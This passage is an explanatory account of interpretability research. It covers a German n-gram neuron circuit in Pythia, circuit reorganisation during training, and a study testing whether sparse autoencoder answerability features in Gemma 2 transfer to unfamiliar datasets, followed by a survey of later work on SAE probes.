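The team chose the 189 trigrams because they depended strongly on L3N669, so the strong dependence at the end of training is partly a result of the selection. Its near absence at first is more informative. The selection also doesn't affect the 10% increase in loss on ordinary German text. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that the paper doesn't establish how many German n-grams work this way. It also doesn't establish whether L3N669 contributes to other circuits.

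It is also unclear how much of this applies to larger models. Gurnee and colleagues found that ablating a single context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2% in Pythia 6.9B, which has about 524,000 neurons. Large models may use many neurons to track the language, in which case a circuit centred on one neuron could be peculiar to small models.

The training schedule may partly explain the sudden change near checkpoint 10. EleutherAI trained Pythia with a learning-rate warm-up, so each training step changed the weights only slightly at first and by more as the warm-up went on. This could have compressed much of the model's learning into a short period. Quirke and colleagues raised this possibility themselves.

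Later studies confirm the timing but don't establish its cause. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, examined repeated training runs of five small Pythia models, including the 70M model. By about step 256, the models' predictions mostly reflected how common each token was, regardless of context. The models began to use context between steps 256 and 2,000, about when the German trigrams should appear, since predicting a trigram requires context. *PolyPythias* (2025) also reports similar learning phases across model sizes and random seeds. But all these models share Pythia's basic training setup, and Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the warm-up may have distorted their results too.

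Evidence beyond Pythia suggests that at least the order of learning is general. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with three architectures. In all of them, predictions first followed the frequencies of single words, then those of progressively longer sequences. Testing whether the warm-up made the change so sudden would require training the same model with a different schedule.

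### What later work found

The idea that a model keeps reorganising itself after its performance has levelled off has held up well. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest parallel. It studied how Pythia models learn to match verbs to their subjects, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". By step 2,000, Pythia 1B did this with 99.0% accuracy, and two attention heads carried most of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a different head had become the most important one, and many of the same neurons had switched to working with it.

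As with the German trigrams, the reorganisation brought little visible benefit. Accuracy slipped to 94.8% by the end of training, although the model's average preference for the correct verb grew slightly. But while the German n-grams came to depend on an extra component, the agreement circuit generally shrank. In the final model, 18 neurons and one head accounted for most of the behaviour.

Induction heads change too, even though they form suddenly. According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), the circuit that first forms and the one at the end of training overlap by only about a third. In one model, the two heads that were most specialised at first later lost nearly all of their specialisation. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a similar change in features, which at first respond to particular tokens and come to represent broader grammatical categories even after accuracy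 has stopped improving.

A model can also become less dependent on a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tracked a circuit in the model OLMo-2-1B that works out which person a sentence refers to. For most of training, the task depended heavily on this circuit, with a necessity score of 50% to 70%. After a short final phase of training on specially selected data, the score fell to between 9% and 13%. A circuit found at one checkpoint may be a poor guide to how the model works at another.

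It is still unclear why models reorganise in this way. Yao and colleagues hypothesise that an early, diffuse circuit may serve as scaffolding for a smaller, more specialised one. That would not explain the German circuit, because the model kept using the original parts and only came to rely on the connection between them.

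## Testing whether sparse autoencoder features generalise, at Oxford

After studying a single neuron at MATS, Heindrich worked at Oxford on the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find. The project began as an attempt to explain these features and became a test of whether they still work on unfamiliar data.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE works on a vector x of a model's activations, such as the residual stream at one token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version as

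encoder: h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

decoder: x̂ = W_D h + b_D

training objective: minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, h, and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. Each entry in h is the activation of one feature. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, which is a column of W_D, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. The first term of the objective penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

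An SAE learns features without being given labels for them. A researcher names a feature afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. SAEs are therefore attractive for exploring a model, but they are hard to check because there is no list of the model's true features to compare them with.

### From circuits to generalisation

Heindrich first wanted to improve the naming step, because the texts that activate a feature can suggest a description that is too broad or misleading. In a proposal on Manifund, Heindrich planned to explain features by the circuits that activate them, and asked for $8,000 in salary and $3,000 for computing. Heindrich cited the German n-gram paper as a track record and also mentioned work on SAEs during "the MATS extension", so Heindrich stayed on after the summer programme.

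One of the methods Heindrich planned to use came from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They treat SAE features as parts of the model and estimate how much each one affects a chosen output. For example, they compare "The teacher" with "The teachers" and measure how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". Replacing the features' activations one at a time would take too long, so the simplest version of the method, attribution patching, uses an approximation:

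effect of a feature ≈ gradient of the output with respect to the feature × change in the feature's activation

If the gradient is 0.5 and the activation changes from 0 to 2, the estimated effect is 1. Two forward passes through the model and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature at once. To explain a feature instead of a verb, a researcher can use that feature's activation as the output and look for earlier features that affect it.

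*Sparse Feature Circuits* reported that in Pythia 70M, the small model Heindrich had studied at MATS, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance at matching verbs to subjects, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained only half. But some of the nodes were error terms, which represent whatever the SAE for a layer failed to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that this made the comparison with neurons unfair.

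Nanda supported the grant in a comment on the proposal. He hoped that circuits would clarify features whose activating texts were ambiguous, but warned that the project was open-ended and might not produce interesting results. Heindrich thought the most likely causes of failure were circuits that were too distributed or that relied on features nobody could interpret.

The first of these problems did occur. In the final report, Heindrich describes applying attribution patching to Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, with data on cybersecurity, sycophancy, bias and answerability. In all four domains the circuits were highly distributed, and features behaved inconsistently across examples from the same domain. A circuit explains little about a feature if it is unclear what the feature represents, so Heindrich turned to studying whether the features generalised at all. Oxford covered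 the other costs, so the whole $11,000 eventually went on salary.

### The answerability test

Heindrich and colleagues chose answerability because it is an abstract property that looks different in different settings. They used an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, probably the one with 9 billion parameters, and Gemma Scope, a set of ready-made SAEs from Google DeepMind. At layers 20 and 31, they used the widest SAEs available, which have about 131,000 features each.

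The main data came from SQuAD, a standard collection of passages with questions about them. The team ran the model on 2,000 examples, half with unanswerable questions, and recorded every feature's activation on the last token. They then picked the features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions, fitted a one-feature probe to each, and tested these probes on other data without refitting.

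| Test data | Examples | What makes a question unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1,800 | The passage doesn't contain the answer |
| IDK | 484 | The passage, often one sentence, doesn't contain the answer |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | A yes/no question comes with the passage for a similar question |
| Equations | 2,000 | A variable has no value |
| Celebrities | 600 | The question is about an invented person |

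The team built the last two datasets themselves. One answerable equation prompt gives n = 53 and v = 90, and the model has to work out n / v. An unanswerable one gives n = 17 and u = 38, but the model has to work out n × t. The celebrity questions are about someone's age and follow a short text that doesn't mention it, so the model has to rely on what it has learned about the person. It might be able to give the age of the actor Gerard Butler, but not that of "Tania Scott", a name made by combining common first names and surnames.

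For comparison, the team trained linear probes on the full residual stream with the same SQuAD examples. The main results use each SAE feature's value before the activation function, which is a weighted sum of the residual stream plus a constant. A linear probe computes the same kind of sum, but its weights are fitted to the labelled examples, whereas the SAE method selects from 131,000 existing sets of weights.

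### What transferred

On SQuAD, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, the best SAE features at layer 31 reached about 0.8 and the linear probe reached 0.9.

Results on the other datasets were uneven for both methods. Several SAE features and the probe did well on equations, and a few features matched the probe on IDK. Some features did fairly well on celebrities, where the probe did badly, but the features did poorly on BoolQ. Performance was generally worse at layer 20. According to Heindrich's final report, no feature was reliably better than the probe across all the unfamiliar datasets.

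The linear probes were also unstable. The team trained them ten times on different random samples of SQuAD, and their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely, even though their directions were very similar. A single training run could therefore have made either method look better.

In a further experiment, rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways made little difference to either method, so the problem isn't simply sensitivity to phrasing. In another, choosing features on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made the results considerably worse. Heindrich and colleagues point out that all of BoolQ's unanswerable questions come from mismatched passages, so training a probe on them covers only one kind of unanswerability.

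Combining features didn't solve the problem either. There are about 8.6 billion possible pairs among 131,000 features, too many to test, so the team built groups one feature at a time. At each step they tried adding each of the 500 best single features to the 50 best groups so far. Groups of up to five features did better on SQuAD, but on unfamiliar data they were no better than the best single feature.

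### A missing feature or a failed search?

The poor transfer may mean that the SAE has no general answerability feature, or that it has one that the search on SQuAD didn't find.

When the team chose features separately for each dataset, a single feature could always reach an accuracy above 0.8, which is the best evidence that the search had failed. Chance alone would not explain such high scores, because if the predictions were random for all 131,000 features, the best would score only about 0.6 on IDK, the smallest dataset, and less on the others. At layer 20, the features that worked well on BoolQ, equations and celebrities were not the ones the team had found with SQuAD. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the standard search can easily fail even when good features are available.

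That is a fair conclusion, but it does not show that any one feature works everywhere. The best feature for equations might only detect a letter that hasn't appeared before, and the best one for celebrities might only detect famous names, in which case neither would be a feature for answerability. A more direct test would be to score every feature on all five datasets and look for one that does well on all of them. So far, the evidence suggests that the search failed to find features that work on individual datasets, but leaves open whether a general feature exists.

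An SAE could plausibly lack a general feature for unanswerable questions because of what Karvonen and colleagues call feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Suppose the model represents "unanswerable" and "equation with an undefined variable" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a token has both properties. An SAE with a feature for each needs two activations of 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs only one activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ, and reconstructs the token equally well. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the general one does not activate on equations. If the same happened for every kind of unanswerable question, no general feature would be left. Heindrich and colleagues also suspect the training objective, along with feature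 splitting, in which a broad concept is divided among several narrower features.

Using the widest SAEs may have made this worse. In *SAEBench*, wider SAEs usually did worse at keeping concepts separate, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause.

A later study suggests that the model may represent answerability more generally than the SAE results imply. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from those for unanswerable ones, at many layers and token positions. They then added each direction to the model's activations and kept the one that most increased the probability of the answer "unanswerable". On unfamiliar datasets, this direction's recall on unanswerable questions fell by 7.4% on average, while that of an ordinary trained classifier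 fell by 30.2%.

Lavi and colleagues used different models and no SAEs. Their test was also easier than one that includes equations and celebrities, because all four of their main datasets pair a question with a passage. Their direction may represent declining to answer more than recognising that a question is unanswerable, because adding enough of it made the models decline 95% of answerable questions too. Still, their results suggest that choosing a direction by its effect on the model's behaviour works better than choosing it by its accuracy on one dataset.

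They also point to a third explanation: a feature may transfer even if its cut-off does not. Suppose a feature averages 2 on answerable SQuAD questions and 6 on unanswerable ones, so the probe's cut-off is 4. If the averages for equations are 5 and 9, the feature still separates the two groups, but the probe labels nearly everything unanswerable and scores about 0.5. Lavi and colleagues found a milder version of this on a dataset that included subjective and philosophical questions, where resetting the cut-off raised the F1 of their SQuAD direction from 57% to 74%. Heindrich and colleagues kept the SQuAD cut-off, so some of their low scores may understate how well the features transferred.

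Most of the limitations Heindrich and colleagues list concern the SAEs. Few good SAEs were available for instruction-tuned models, so the main results cover only Gemma 2. The team tried SAEs for Llama 3 but found no usable answerability features. They also note that an SAE's features depend heavily on its training data and settings. Finally, they deliberately used simple probing methods, which did not give the best possible results.

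Training data may matter a good deal here. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, say they trained the Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models on ordinary web-style text rather than the models' own replies. In a 2025 test on detecting harmful requests, further training on chat data closed about half the gap between SAE probes and linear probes. But linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar data than probes trained on the original activations. For that concept, at least, the SAE seems to have lost some of the relevant information, so a better search among its features would not recover it.

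### How useful are SAEs?

Other studies of SAE probes have been more negative than Heindrich's. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested on 113 datasets whether adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods improved results. They found no consistent benefit, even with little data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. On eight datasets with a shift between training and test data, ordinary linear probes generally did better. The team had earlier published a more favourable post, which Heindrich and colleagues cited, but in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they called the new results "substantially more negative".

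Smith and colleagues found that linear probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Probes using about 20 SAE features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Heindrich's linear probes were unstable, perhaps because he and his colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on very different tasks, whereas Smith and colleagues trained theirs on several kinds of jailbreak. Partly because of its results, the DeepMind team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

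Nanda called SAEs one of the most promising areas of interpretability when he backed Heindrich's grant, but he now sees a narrower use for them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he says they are good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect. Heindrich was testing for a known concept, answerability, which is the kind of task where SAEs tend to do badly.

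*Sparse Feature Circuits* has a good example of the more promising use. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely heavily on gender. A person then looked through the SAE features it used and removed those that seemed to be about gender. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 62% to 88.5%, without any new labelled examples. Anthropic continues to develop SAEs, and its researchers called them "a valuable tool" in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*.

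It is hard to tell whether SAEs are improving, because the measures used to judge them are in doubt. *SAEBench* scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures and found that better reconstruction didn't reliably lead to better results on other measures. A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, which learns features at several levels of generality, did best on five of the eight. But Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concluded that researchers should stop using two of those five. At some settings, both gave SAEs lower scores the longer the SAEs were trained. Chanin, who had helped to create *SAEBench*, found that the most reliable measure was the one based on Kantamneni's 113 datasets.

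*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites Heindrich's paper as evidence of poor generalisation and raises a more basic doubt about SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts fixed at, or held close to, random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 for probing. The result is striking, but one of the main baselines was less random than it sounds. It kept each feature's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start, which still allows a similarity of up to about 0.6 to a direction unrelated to the start. The experiment shows that good scores on the usual tests aren't enough to validate an SAE's features, but it doesn't show that normal SAEs learn nothing.

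Some researchers are trying to fix the generalisation problem. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that a different training objective substantially improved SAE probes on unfamiliar data, although probes on the original activations still did better. The improvement fits Heindrich's suspicion about the objective. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both SAEs and linear probes can fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. It proposes replacing the SAE's encoder, which calculates all the activations in one step, with a separate search on each input for the best few features.

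Others question whether circuits need SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, returned to the verb-agreement task from *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They argue that earlier comparisons with SAE features used the wrong baseline: the individual numbers in a feed-forward layer's output, each of which already mixes many neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better method to estimate each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons accounted for almost all of the behaviour, roughly the same as the number of SAE features needed.

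This weakens one of the main reasons for building circuits from SAE features, which Heindrich had planned to do. But a small circuit isn't necessarily easy to understand. When Arora and colleagues traced how the model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important neurons and hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The results on verb agreement also don't show whether neurons would do any better than SAE features on something as abstract as answerability.
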